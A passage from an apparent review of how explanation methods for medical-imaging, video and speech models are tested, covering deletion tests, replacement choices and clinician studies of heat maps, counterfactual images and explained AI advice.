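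With black patches, the best method beat the random ordering by only 0.009, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. With attention masking, the best method's lead over random was 0.176. The heat maps were the same in both tests, so a researcher who used only black patches could have wrongly concluded that all of them were useless.

The black results are all close to 0.333, the average that a model would get if it gave the same three probabilities for every image. This suggests that a few extreme patches were enough to make the output nearly unrelated to the scan. The problem came more from the extreme value than from the dark colour, since replacing patches with the darkest value in the scan gave almost as large a lead as attention masking. This replacement also works without access to the network's internals.

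In the deletion tests by Poolpol and colleagues, the replacement mainly affected whether the test could distinguish good maps from random ones. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout were the best two methods in all four columns, and the differences that changed their order were well within the margin of error. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The results for GMAR are harder to interpret because the paper gives its area under attention masking as 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another.

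Maps did not have to look a particular way to score well. In an example with a malignant tumour, all the class-specific maps highlighted the lesion, but the methods' scores differed widely. In an example without a lesion, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout produced noticeably different maps, although their overall scores were almost the same.

### Maps for one class and maps for all classes

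Grad-CAM maps are class-specific, so the method can produce one map for "malignant" and another for "benign". Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout are class-agnostic, so they give the same map whichever diagnosis the user asks about. A deletion test tracks the model's confidence in one class, which favours class-specific maps made for that class.

To compare the methods on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes. With attention masking, this raised Grad-CAM's deletion area from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random ordering's 0.512, and Gradient Attention Rollout's from 0.336 to 0.409. Last-layer Attention scored 0.407 and Attention Rollout 0.413, so the two attention methods now did about as well as Gradient Attention Rollout and better than Grad-CAM.

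Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the class-specific methods' advantage comes from having information about the class. But a doctor who asks why the model reported cancer wants that information, so the advantage still matters for her question. The averaging may also have harmed Grad-CAM in another way, because it used absolute gradients, whereas Grad-CAM normally discards evidence against a class. The researchers do not claim that their averaging is the best possible.

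The classifier was weak, with 57% accuracy on the test samples and 53% of malignant cases detected. The test is still valid, because faithfulness concerns which parts of the input drove a prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct. But the ranking may not carry over to a stronger classifier, which might rely mainly on lesions, whereas this one used scattered cues. A method that suits scattered cues could then lose its lead. The study also covers only one network and one task.

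### Masking and pruning video

Video offers more ways to run the test, because researchers can remove whole frames or parts of frames. Trędowicz and colleagues scored four explanation methods, none of which perturbs the input, at three levels:

- At the frame level, they ranked and removed whole frames.
- At the patch level, they ranked the patches within each frame.
- At the joint level, they ranked all the patches of all the frames together.

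They also removed content by masking or pruning it. Masking replaces the content with the clip's average and keeps the clip's length. Pruning deletes the content, so the network receives a shorter sequence. As in the closing-door example, masking can look like a flash, while pruning makes objects appear to jump.

The score is the insertion area minus the deletion area, calculated from 14 steps of one sixteenth each. Random orderings scored between −0.02 and −0.03 in most cases, rather than exactly zero, because the steps stop at 14 sixteenths and the insertion clips therefore contain slightly less of the original on average than the deletion clips. A map that always ranked the centre of the picture first scored 0.10 at the patch level on Something-Something V2, although it used neither the clip nor the network. A fixed centre map is therefore a stricter control than a random one when the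 action is usually in the middle.

The best method depended on the level, so a map can evidently be good at finding the right moment but less good at finding the right place. In the masking results for one network on Kinetics-400, a collection of clips of human actions, READ narrowly led at the frame level, with 0.144 against 0.139 for MambaLRP, a method that traces the output back through the network. At the joint level, MambaLRP led by 0.547 to 0.452.

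The choice between masking and pruning also mattered. READ gives less weight to patches on which different layers of the network disagree. When the researchers weakened this step, the joint score on Something-Something V2 improved by 6.4 standard errors with masking but fell by 4.1 standard errors with pruning. A developer tuning an explanation method could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the two versions of the test.

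In another experiment, the researchers kept only the highest-ranked frames and masked the rest. On COIN, a collection of instructional videos, the network was sometimes more accurate with a moderate number of frames than with the whole clip. Removing input can therefore take away distractions as well as evidence, so the output may not fall steadily even when the ranking is good.

### Changing the gender of a translation

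Deletion tests are harder to score for speech translation because the model can output any sentence when the recording is damaged. When Conti and colleagues tested their maps of why a model chose "curiosa" over "curioso", they recorded coverage and flip rate at each step. Coverage is the share of cases in which the translation still contains either form, and the flip rate is the share of those cases in which the gender has changed.

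In translations into French, masking the top 5% of features turned more than 70% of the remaining feminine forms into masculine ones. For masculine forms, the flip rate levelled off at about 30%. These percentages exclude translations that no longer contained either form. If half the terms remained and 70% of those flipped, only 35% of all terms would have changed gender. Coverage was still above 30% with 20% of the features masked, but the researchers considered the recordings too degraded to interpret beyond that point.

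In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) used the same maps to investigate which parts of a voice determine the gender. Masking between 1% and 20% of the most salient features flipped the gender in 37% to 47% of examples, depending on the language and model. They analysed only these examples because, they argue, the flip shows that the features are causally involved.

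The flip shows that masking those features changed the output, but not that masking others would have left it unchanged, and the paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen features. That comparison matters because, with the more accurate model, 61% of feminine forms flipped in Spanish but only 19% of masculine ones. When the researchers removed the sound entirely, the same model preferred masculine forms, with an average probability of 0.76 in Spanish. Almost any change that hides the speaker's voice might therefore push a feminine form towards the masculine. The less common flips from masculine to feminine are better evidence, since they go against the model's default.

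"I" was the highest-scoring word in 36% to 46% of this model's flipped examples, compared with 25% to 33% of all examples. The researchers conclude that the model links the gendered word to the speaker through "I" and gets the speaker's gender from the sound of that word. Scores were also higher in the formant range than in the pitch range, but nearly every flip involved masking at least one feature in the pitch range, so the test does not rule out pitch. The findings cover fewer than half of the examples, and the model may have determined gender differently in the rest.

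### One explanation as the standard for another

Researchers sometimes treat one explanation as the reference and compare others with it, which avoids running a deletion test on every method. Papi and colleagues compared attention weights with SPES maps in this way. They report that attention captures about half of the relevance, based on correlations between 0.49 and 0.63, but a correlation is not a share. A straight-line relationship with the attention weights would account for 24% to 40% of the variation in the SPES scores, which is the square of those correlations.

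The agreement also depended on how the researchers simplified the SPES maps. Attention weights have no frequency axis, so they had to reduce the scores at each moment of the spectrogram to one number. In a trial on one model, the correlation was 0.57 with the highest score and 0.46 with the average. They chose the highest because it did better on a deletion test.

Papi and colleagues then ran the deletion test on the attention weights, scoring it by the area under the word error rate curve, where higher is better. Attention scored 41.2, the simplified SPES maps 52.9 and the full SPES maps 91.3. The team takes this as a sign that the weakness lies in attention rather than in the reference.

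Comparing 41.2 with 91.3 is unfair because the full maps can select single frequencies, while attention can only select whole moments. The comparison with 52.9 is fairer, but it still favours SPES because both SPES and the test set parts of the spectrogram to zero. If zeros affect the recogniser in some unusual way, the SPES maps already reflect that effect, unlike attention. Repeating the test with noise or another replacement would show how much of SPES's lead remains.

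### What a good score supports

A good deletion score supports the claim that, for the model and replacement tested, removing the highlighted units changes the output more than removing others does. The claim is much stronger if the explanation clearly beats a random ordering and a fixed map, including with a replacement that the explanation method did not use.

However, an average over a test set doesn't show whether an individual explanation is faithful. A method could be right for 80 patients and badly wrong for 20 and still have a good average. A hospital could draw the curve for an individual patient, but would still need curves from several random orderings of the same scan for comparison.

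The score also does not show which feature of a region the model used. If covering a lung lesion lowers the predicted risk, the model may have responded to the lesion's shape, its brightness or a drain beside it. If the same evidence appears in two places, the output falls only when both are removed, so a map that highlights both can score poorly at the start of the deletion curve.

### Can retraining or realistic removal repair the test?

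One way to address these problems is to retrain the model on images with the highlighted regions removed. The new model has been trained on images with gaps, so a fall in its accuracy should reflect lost information. Poolpol and colleagues report that a benchmark of this kind, by Hooker and others, found several explanation methods little better than random.

But the retrained model may use different evidence from the original. The hospital's model, for example, relies on a scanner label, which a faithful map would highlight. If researchers remove the label from every image and retrain, the new model can learn to recognise the lesions instead, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The map then gets a poor score even though it correctly showed what the original model used, because the test measures whether a model needs the label to do the task.

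Rong and colleagues showed that retraining can also leak information through the shape of the removed region. They warn that some evaluation strategies require too much computation to be practical. Testing seven methods at ten levels of removal would mean training 70 networks.

Another reply is to keep the original model and make the removal realistic. Cohen and colleagues filled in the removed pixels with a generator and measured the gap between the scores of explanation methods and the score of a random choice of pixels. For two convolutional networks, the gap was at least 37% and 13% larger than with older replacements. For a vision transformer, the results were similar to those with blurring or average colours. Realistic removal can therefore make the test more sensitive, but the benefit depends on the network. A generator may also put back the evidence that the test was meant to remove.

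The same difficulty affects attempts to measure how reliable a replacement is. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which compares replacements on radar images of floods, describes one such measure, the R-OMS score. This score is the model's confidence in the original class after part of the input is removed. High confidence suggests that the replacement caused few artefacts, but it could also mean that the replacement failed to remove anything important.

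Blücher and colleagues propose combining the two orders of removal in a measure called the symmetric relevance gain, which subtracts the area for most-important-first removal from the area for least-important-first removal. In the four-unit example, this gives 0.66 − 0.35 = 0.31. If a replacement does general damage that lowers both areas by 0.1, the difference stays the same. They found that the measure ranked explanation methods consistently across 40 ways of removing features, an improvement over a test whose winner changes with the replacement. Consistent rankings don't prove faithfulness, though, since the 40 replacements could share a flaw. The measure also cannot help if the first removal destroys the model's output.

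Removal is easiest to do well when researchers make the images themselves. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, created images of synthetic birds that stay coherent when a whole part, such as a beak, is removed. No one can do this with a patient's scan. A developer can instead train a medical model from the start on scans with randomly placed gaps, so that gaps are part of the training distribution and their positions carry no information about the diagnosis. If the hospital uses a different version of the model with its patients, the test has examined the wrong one.

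## What clinicians understand from an explanation

An explanation that passes every deletion test can still mislead a doctor who misreads it. Researchers therefore have to study people to find out what clinicians learn from explanations, and their studies measure four things.

### Liking an explanation and understanding it

Some studies measure which explanation clinicians prefer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bergomi and colleagues with ten clinicians and a model that predicts whether a patient needs to go to hospital. The clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of cases.

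Karagoz and colleagues surveyed 97 clinicians, who rated explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses as easy to understand. The type of explanation is unclear because Ud Din and colleagues describe the explanations as Grad-CAM in their text but list the study under LIME and SHAP in their table of methods.

A more demanding approach is to ask people to predict what the model will do. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) gave people chest X-rays with explanations and asked them to guess a classifier's answers.

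Researchers can also test whether people can tell a good explanation from a bad one. This is difficult with medical images, because someone must first know which explanations are good. Adebayo and colleagues came close to such a test in their study of dog photographs, because they knew which network was flawed, but participants rated the network rather than the explanation. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) describes a related task, in which two radiologists rated their confidence that each of 240 predictions was correct. But a radiologist can often spot a wrong prediction from the X-ray alone, even when the explanation is poor.

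Researchers can test whether clinicians understand an explanation by asking them to predict the model's output or to tell good explanations from bad ones, because clinicians can get these tasks wrong. Asking which explanation they prefer does not test understanding, since a preference has no right answer. When clinicians say they understand an explanation, researchers can check this only by also giving them a task.

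In the portable-scanner example, the doctor might like the map that highlights the lesion, rate it as clear, and predict that the model would report no disease if someone covered the lesion. She would be wrong, because the model uses the scanner's label. A test with ordinary X-rays from that hospital might not reveal her mistake, since the label and the disease usually occur together and most of her predictions would be right. A good prediction test therefore needs some images for which a mistaken idea of the model leads to a wrong prediction.

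### The 2026 review

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases, up to 17 November 2025, for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical-image models. Of 5,687 records, 51 met their criteria. Only 12 of the 51 appeared in journals aimed mainly at practising clinicians, so clinicians are unlikely to see most of this evidence.

The review counts 101 uses of explanation methods across these studies. Gradient methods account for 45 and perturbation methods for 23, including nine uses of SHAP and six of LIME.

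Of the 33 studies with a dedicated measure of understanding, 25 reported a positive result. The measures included comprehension tasks, ratings of clarity and a general usability questionnaire, so this figure doesn't show how often clinicians passed a comprehension test. Clinicians rated explanations as useful in 20 of the 22 studies that measured usefulness.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that heat maps and other methods that score parts of an image are more often linked to better perceptions of AI than to better decisions. This may be partly because 21 of the 51 studies collected only experts' impressions or questionnaire answers. But several of the more rigorous experiments measured decisions and found little or no benefit from adding a heat map to the AI's advice.

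The review rates only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Ud Din and colleagues first scored each study on five quality criteria and then adjusted the rating for sample size. A study with fewer than 10 clinicians counted as high risk whatever its score, and one with 10 to 19 as moderate. Samples of 20 or more needed no adjustment. They based these thresholds, which they call somewhat arbitrary, on research into how many experts are needed for a stable consensus and how many interviews are needed before new ones add little.

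The rule guards against treating the opinion of a few enthusiasts as the view of a profession, a real danger when the median study has ten participants. But a small sample makes a result imprecise and doesn't bias it. Under the rule, a careful experiment in which nine radiologists each read hundreds of images gets the same rating as an informal demonstration to one colleague.

The review also relied partly on AI. Two people independently screened only 86 of the abstracts and agreed on 78%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, then screened all the records, and one researcher resolved cases where its decisions differed from the human reviewers'. At the next stage, two reviewers read 123 full articles, while Claude screened and extracted data from 120. A person checked every decision to include or exclude an article, but Ud Din and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's extraction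 may have influenced their interpretation.

The review should have excluded at least one study under its own requirement that health professionals evaluate the explanations. In the experiment by Mertes and colleagues, one of the review's eight low-risk studies, only eight of 118 participants had any experience in health care. The review counts all 118 as clinicians, about one in seven of its total of 861. It also treats this experiment as the strongest evidence that counterfactual images and similar explanations work better than heat maps, so the case for using these alternatives with doctors is weaker than the review suggests.

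The review covers only imaging, not patient records or sound recordings. It lists one study of clinical video, in which Liu and colleagues used Grad-CAM with a system that grades narrowing of the carotid artery from ultrasound. The review counts this among the studies that measured understanding, but that could mean a rating of how clear the explanation was. A comprehension test for video would have to check whether clinicians know which moments of the clip the model used, as well as which parts of the image. For example, the test could have them predict how the model's output would change if part of the clip were missing.

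### Counterfactual images against LIME

Mertes and colleagues trained a network to distinguish X-rays of healthy lungs from X-rays of lungs with pneumonia, which usually appears as cloudy areas. They recruited participants online and randomly assigned each to one of three types of explanation. One group saw counterfactual images, in which a generator had added or removed cloudiness. Another saw the five super-pixels that LIME ranked highest. The third saw heat maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network without perturbing the image.

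1. Participants completed a tutorial and had to pass a quiz about the X-rays and the explanation.
2. They looked at an X-ray and moved a slider that gradually turned it into the counterfactual image or added the heat map.
3. They said whether they themselves thought it showed pneumonia.
4. They predicted the AI's answer, rated their confidence, and then learned what the AI had answered.
5. After 12 X-rays, they described what they thought the AI paid attention to.

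The study included the third step because people in a pilot study had often assumed that the AI reasoned as they did. The choice of images also helped to distinguish participants' reasoning from the AI's. The AI was wrong on six of the 12 images, so someone who diagnosed every patient correctly and assumed the AI would agree would have predicted only half of its answers.

The table shows the advantage of counterfactual images as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of 0.5 is usually considered medium and 0.8 large.

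| Measure | Compared with LIME | Compared with LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's answers | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| Describing what the AI uses | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Confidence in detecting pneumonia with such explanations in future | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Trust in the AI | Not significant | 0.58 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a value of 1.55 means the average person in the counterfactual group predicted the AI better than about 94% of the LIME group. The counterfactual group was also more confident, but only about predictions that were correct.

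Ud Din and colleagues report that counterfactual images produced more trust than both heat-map methods, but the original paper, by Mertes and colleagues, found no significant difference from LIME (p = 0.07). The LIME group trusted the AI about as much as the counterfactual group did but understood it much less, a difference that measuring trust alone would have missed. Mertes and colleagues suggest that the LIME group's trust may not have been justified.

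However, the prediction task gave counterfactual images an advantage. These images show what would reverse the AI's answer, so if the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the AI's answer must have been "pneumonia". A participant could work this out without knowing how the AI would classify another X-ray. LIME's super-pixels show where the evidence was, but not which answer it supported. In a stricter test, participants would train with the explanations, then predict the AI's answers for new X-rays without them.

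The written descriptions are better evidence, since participants had to describe what they had learned. They scored points for saying that the AI associated cloudiness with pneumonia and clear lungs with health. But Mertes and colleagues based these correct answers on how the training images were labelled, and did not test which features the network used. If the network had learned a shortcut, such as a mark left by one type of scanner, a participant who noticed the shortcut would have scored zero.

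It is also uncertain whether doctors would benefit as much. The generator changed the images so strongly that beginners could easily see the differences. Mertes and colleagues warn that experts might find these changes exaggerated. They also expect counterfactual images to help most when a disease changes the texture of an image, as pneumonia does, and make no general claim about diseases whose diagnosis depends on the position of an object.

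### What clinicians ask for

Wysocki, Mak and colleagues (2025), in *Translating the machine*, interviewed 27 clinicians (ten eye specialists, ten other eye-care practitioners and seven oncologists) about AI analyses of retinal scans, which doctors can use to look for eye damage from cancer drugs. The clinicians generally agreed that they knew too little about working with AI and wanted more training.

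Ud Din and colleagues report that clinicians' comprehension varied across the six types of output they saw, and that they often overestimated their own understanding. The outputs included gradient heat maps and influential training examples, but apparently no LIME or SHAP. Explanations increased the clinicians' trust when the AI's output matched expert opinion. When the case was complex and the AI was wrong, explanations appropriately reduced the trust of experienced clinicians, but less experienced ones gave mixed responses. Experienced clinicians may have recognised the wrong diagnosis without help, so this difference does not show that they understood the explanations better.

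Clinicians in several other studies wanted explanations in terms they already use. In research the review describes, five gastroenterologists considered explanations based on medical concepts more clinically relevant than gradient heat maps. In a study at six hospitals, 46 clinicians used a system that outlined anatomical structures to explain its assessment of fetal ultrasound images. They found the outlines useful in 72% of cases.

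Ten radiologists assessed explanations of AI predictions on prostate MRI, including SHAP, and rated all of them poorly, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places. The maps may have misrepresented the model, or the model may have relied on the wrong places. Poor agreement between maps and expert outlines is ambiguous in the same way.

More detailed explanations do not necessarily help clinicians. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast-cancer predictions, starting with a confidence score and adding maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians found the AI harder to understand as detail was added, and their trust in it did not change significantly.

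Doctors need more than explanations of single predictions. In a 2020 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi argued that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like theirs. A heat map of the patient's scan cannot show this.

Asking clinicians what they want is a sensible way to design an explanation, but researchers also use their opinions to validate explanations. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues) examined 371 studies and found that 193 had validated their explanations. Of these, 104 relied on experts or users and only 10 on quantitative measures alone. Much of this validation provides little evidence of faithfulness, because experts looking at a heat map can judge only whether it is plausible.

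### How people misread heat maps

A common mistake is to treat a highlighted region as the reason for a prediction. A heat map shows only where the model found evidence, and the reader has to work out what that evidence was. In the pneumonia study, the same area can be highlighted in a cloudy lung and a clear lung, because the network must use that area to tell them apart. One participant nevertheless concluded that the AI "needs to see the green near the bottom of the chest" to predict healthy lungs, although green was only the colour of the overlay.

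Other participants named body parts, and one wrote that the AI paid attention to the spine, heart, abdomen and armpits when it predicted pneumonia. Mertes and colleagues consider such answers a sign that heat maps distracted people from the cloudiness. However, the network may have used something outside the lungs, in which case the participant read the map correctly. The participants were also mostly laypeople, and a radiologist would know that armpits have little to do with pneumonia.

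A different risk for radiologists is trusting a map because it highlights what they expected to see. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a guide for radiologists, discusses cases where two methods disagree, for example when LIME highlights a lung mass and Grad-CAM highlights the edge of the image. Choosing the map that fits one's own diagnosis is confirmation bias, and it defeats the main purpose of an explanation, which is to reveal unexpected behaviour. The guide advises radiologists to consult validation data, report the disagreement to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and make their own judgement without relying on either map.

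Designers may introduce misunderstandings by simplifying the display. Mertes and colleagues left out the regions that counted against the prediction because showing them had confused people in the pilot study. The simpler display is easier to read, but a user could think that all the evidence supported the AI's answer when the evidence was almost evenly split.

### False reassurance and the case for audits

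Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to help doctors make decisions about individual patients, because users have to supply the missing reason for a prediction themselves. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, give the example of a heat map that highlights a kidney. The doctor recognises the kidney but cannot tell whether the model did too or responded to something else in the same area. If she assumes that the model recognised it, she becomes more confident without any new evidence that the prediction is right.

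Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, use the term "ersatz understanding" for the mistaken belief that an explanation has helped someone understand the black box better. Even a faithful explanation may be falsely reassuring. In her talk, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people were less likely to notice a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula. The formula was the model's actual calculation, so a more faithful explanation would not have solved the problem.

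Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing models rigorously on both the developer's own data and data from elsewhere, and advise against requiring explanations for clinical use.

Cinà and colleagues accept that users often cannot judge an explanation of a single image, but argue that this problem is smaller for patient records. A pixel means nothing by itself, whereas a blood glucose level has a clear clinical meaning. If an explanation lists glucose and body mass index as the main reasons for a prediction, a doctor can consider whether they make sense for her patient. This helps, but it only makes the explanation easier to read. SHAP with conditional replacement can still credit a laboratory value that the model never uses, and the doctor would find that value just as meaningful.

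They also compare explanations with p-values, which many researchers misunderstand, yet no one concludes that science should abandon significance tests. They recommend training instead. Training could correct some mistakes, such as taking the colour of an overlay for part of the image, but it could not teach doctors to recognise an unfaithful heat map by eye, because nothing in the map shows that it is unfaithful.

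Cinà and colleagues' strongest argument is that explanations help the people who build and monitor models. Developers can use them to discard a clinically implausible model before anyone pays for a trial, and hospitals can use them to look for errors that affect particular groups of patients. Cinà and colleagues do not regard this as a substitute for clinical trials. Ghassemi also supports using explanations to audit models, so the two sides disagree mainly about the value of explanations to a doctor treating a patient.

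Unlike that doctor, an auditor can look at explanations of thousands of predictions, compare hospitals, and test any suspicion directly. If heat maps often highlight a hospital tag, she can cover the tags and count how many predictions change. She only needs the explanations to suggest what to test, so an occasional false alarm wastes some time but need not affect a patient's treatment.

Auditors who skip the test can still be misled. Harvard Catalyst reports that some clinical practices already use heat maps for quality assurance when AI reads chest X-rays. Results from Saporta and colleagues and from Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a practice relying on these maps alone could reject a good model or fail to notice that a model relies on a shortcut.

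Cinà and colleagues want doctors to contribute to audits by reporting explanations that look wrong. A doctor who sees the armpits highlighted on a pneumonia scan could report the case without deciding what it means. The hospital would then need someone with access to the model to investigate. It would also still have to search for problems itself, because doctors are unlikely to report a misleading explanation that looks right.

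## Experiments comparing AI advice with and without an explanation

A hospital can use explanations to audit a model even if they do nothing for the doctor who treats a patient. Whether they help that doctor depends on their decision benefit. To measure it, researchers need to know how accurately people decide in three conditions: unaided, with the AI's advice alone, and with the advice plus an explanation. The overall gain then splits into two parts:

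A₂ − A₀ = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁)

where A₀ is the unaided accuracy, A₁ the accuracy with advice and A₂ the accuracy with advice and an explanation. The first bracket is the effect of the advice, and the second is the decision benefit of the explanation.

In one experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's advice and 88.5% when a heat map was added. The advice accounted for 5.2 points of the 6.0-point gain, but without an advice-only condition the whole gain would have appeared to come from "explainable AI". If every surgeon read every scan in each condition, the heat map's 0.8 points amount to seven more correct readings out of 875. The advice eliminated about 30% of the surgeons' errors, and the heat map about 7% of those that remained.

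The advice also has to be identical with and without the explanation, or a better prediction will look like a benefit of explaining it. People who see the same images twice may improve with practice. Researchers can keep this from biasing the comparison by varying the order or by assigning each person to a single condition, though the second option needs more people because skill varies widely. The AI must sometimes be wrong, because anyone who copies an AI that is always right gets a perfect score, whatever the explanation.

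The table summarises six experiments, one of which tested two groups. Effects are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Users | Task | Explanation | Design | Effect of advice | Added effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 neurosurgeons | Read 25 brain MRI scans | Heat map | Unaided, with advice, with both | +5.2 | +0.8 |
| Dermatologists, 2024 | Tell melanomas from moles | Named features and marked regions, learned from dermatologists | Three phases | Positive | Not significant |
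| 76 dermatologists, 2025 | Tell melanomas from moles | Same type as in 2024 | Same images with advice, then with both | Not measured | +2.8 |
| 121 telehealth providers | Diagnose strep throat | Feature contributions, similar cases or performance figures | Clinical score first, then explained advice on other cases | Not measured | Not measured |
| 623 lay people | Tell melanomas from moles | Heat map, similar images or text | One type of display per person, with and without AI | +4.8 | +0.7, +1.5 and +2.9; not significant |
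| 153 primary care physicians | Name a skin disease | Heat map, similar images or text | One type of display per person, with and without AI | +25.8 | −8.1 for text; no type significant |
| 101 radiologists | Diagnose 20 CT or MRI cases | List of possible diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning | One condition per person | +5.0, not significant | −2.5 for lists, +7.2 for reasoning |

### Explanations modelled on a dermatologist's

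A heat map can highlight part of a lesion without showing whether the model responded to a suspicious feature there or to a surgeon's pen mark. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) call this the interpretability gap. They tried to close it with a system that names the features dermatologists look for and marks where it detects them.

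Their system is a concept-bottleneck model, trained on explanations that dermatologists had written and marked on images. It predicts recognisable features as well as a diagnosis, and does not perturb the image. Its explanations agreed well with those of dermatologists. Participants became more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more than they trusted an AI without explanations, but the explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy compared with the AI's advice alone.

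A follow-up experiment did find that dermatologists were more accurate with an explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 magnified images of melanomas and moles while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The dermatologists first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis, then saw them again with an explanation added. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of moles they identified correctly) rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013).

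An increase of 2.8 points is less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The reported effect size implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 5.0 points, so the true benefit could be well under one point. An effect that small would be easy to miss, so the two studies may not conflict.

Practice could also explain some of the gain, because everyone saw the explanations on their second look at the images and no comparison group looked twice without them. The eye tracker may also have contributed to the gain, since dermatologists who know that a camera is following their eyes may read an explanation more carefully than they would in a clinic. Chanda and colleagues wrote in 2024 that participants in the only earlier large study of this kind had mostly ignored the explanations.

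The 2025 study also used a modified classifier. The 2024 version was trained only on images that dermatologists had annotated, which limited its accuracy on new images. The researchers added an output layer that was also trained on unannotated images. The new classifier had a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on images from the same sources as its training data and 76.9% on images from other sources.

A better classifier could turn persuasion into accuracy. When a dermatologist and the AI disagree about whether a lesion is a melanoma or a mole, exactly one of them is right. If an explanation persuades her to switch to the AI's answer, the average gain is

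gain = s · (2q − 1)

where s is the share of cases in which she switches and q is the share of those switches in which the AI is right. If explanations make dermatologists switch in 10% of cases and the AI is right in half of these, accuracy doesn't change. If it is right in 64% of them, accuracy rises by 2.8 points. Explanations that simply made dermatologists trust the AI more could therefore have had no effect in 2024 and a positive one in 2025. This is a hypothesis, and testing it would require counting how often the dermatologists switched to right and to wrong answers.

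The extra layer may also have made the explanations less faithful. If it makes its diagnosis without using the listed features, those features can describe the lesion correctly without being the reason for the diagnosis. The gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful, since unfaithful explanations can improve decisions too.

### Throat infections without a comparison group

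In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to support an AI's diagnosis of strep throat from a smartphone photograph. The participants were 121 clinicians who treat patients remotely. Each saw one type of support:

- Feature contributions appeared as a bar chart of four signs (redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue), with bars above or below zero for evidence for or against strep.
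- Similar cases consisted of two photographs that resembled the patient's and had the same AI diagnosis, plus two with the opposite diagnosis.
- Performance figures gave the AI's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values next to those of a rapid strep test.

Only the first two are local explanations, because performance figures are the same for every patient.

Before seeing the AI, all participants diagnosed four patients using the Modified Centor Score, a standard rule based on age and symptoms. They then diagnosed four other patients with the AI. Their accuracy was higher with the AI, and they agreed with it more often than with the Centor Score. But they said they trusted it less, and they sent more patients for an in-person confirmatory test.

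This shows that clinicians can follow advice they do not fully trust. It does not show whether the explanation improved their decisions, because no group saw the AI's diagnosis alone. The comparison with the Centor Score was also biased in favour of the AI, which gave a plain "positive" or "negative". The score gave patients with strep a probability of only 11% to 17%, and those without it 5% to 10%, so a clinician who took these numbers literally would have judged strep unlikely in every case.

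Gomez and colleagues tested the display before anyone had built the AI, so they wrote its answers by hand, and all of them were correct. This is a sensible way to develop an interface, but a clinician who copied every answer would have got a perfect score. The bar charts were also mock-ups. The researchers name Shapley values as a tool that could produce such charts from a working classifier, but the charts clinicians saw did not show actual Shapley values.

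### Skin images, lay people and physicians

In *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues compared several types of explanation with a prediction alone. The 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, gives the detailed results, and accounts of the published version agree with it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an announcement from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, repeats the main figures for lay people. A summary on the Japanese technology site TechFeed gives the preprint's accuracy figures for both lay people and physicians, but names the wrong lead author.

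The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays:

- the AI's prediction and its confidence, with no explanation;
- the prediction with a Grad-CAM heat map;
- the prediction with similar images that had the same diagnosis;
- the prediction with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images.

Every participant judged each image with and without the AI. Half gave their own answer first, and the other half saw the AI's answer first and reconsidered after it had disappeared.

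A separate image network made the predictions, and GPT-4V wrote a reason for whatever the network had predicted. In one case, the network mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V explained that one half of the mole did not match the other. The heat maps came from the network itself, whereas GPT-4V had no access to the network's reasoning, so its explanations could be plausible but were faithful only by coincidence.

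The 623 lay participants each judged whether 12 skin images showed a melanoma or a mole. Half the images showed dark skin. The researchers chose each participant's images so that the AI was right about ten of the 12. Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it, mainly because people became better at recognising harmless moles. The gap in accuracy between light and dark skin also narrowed, from 3.3 percentage points to 1.7.

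| Display | Overall change | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

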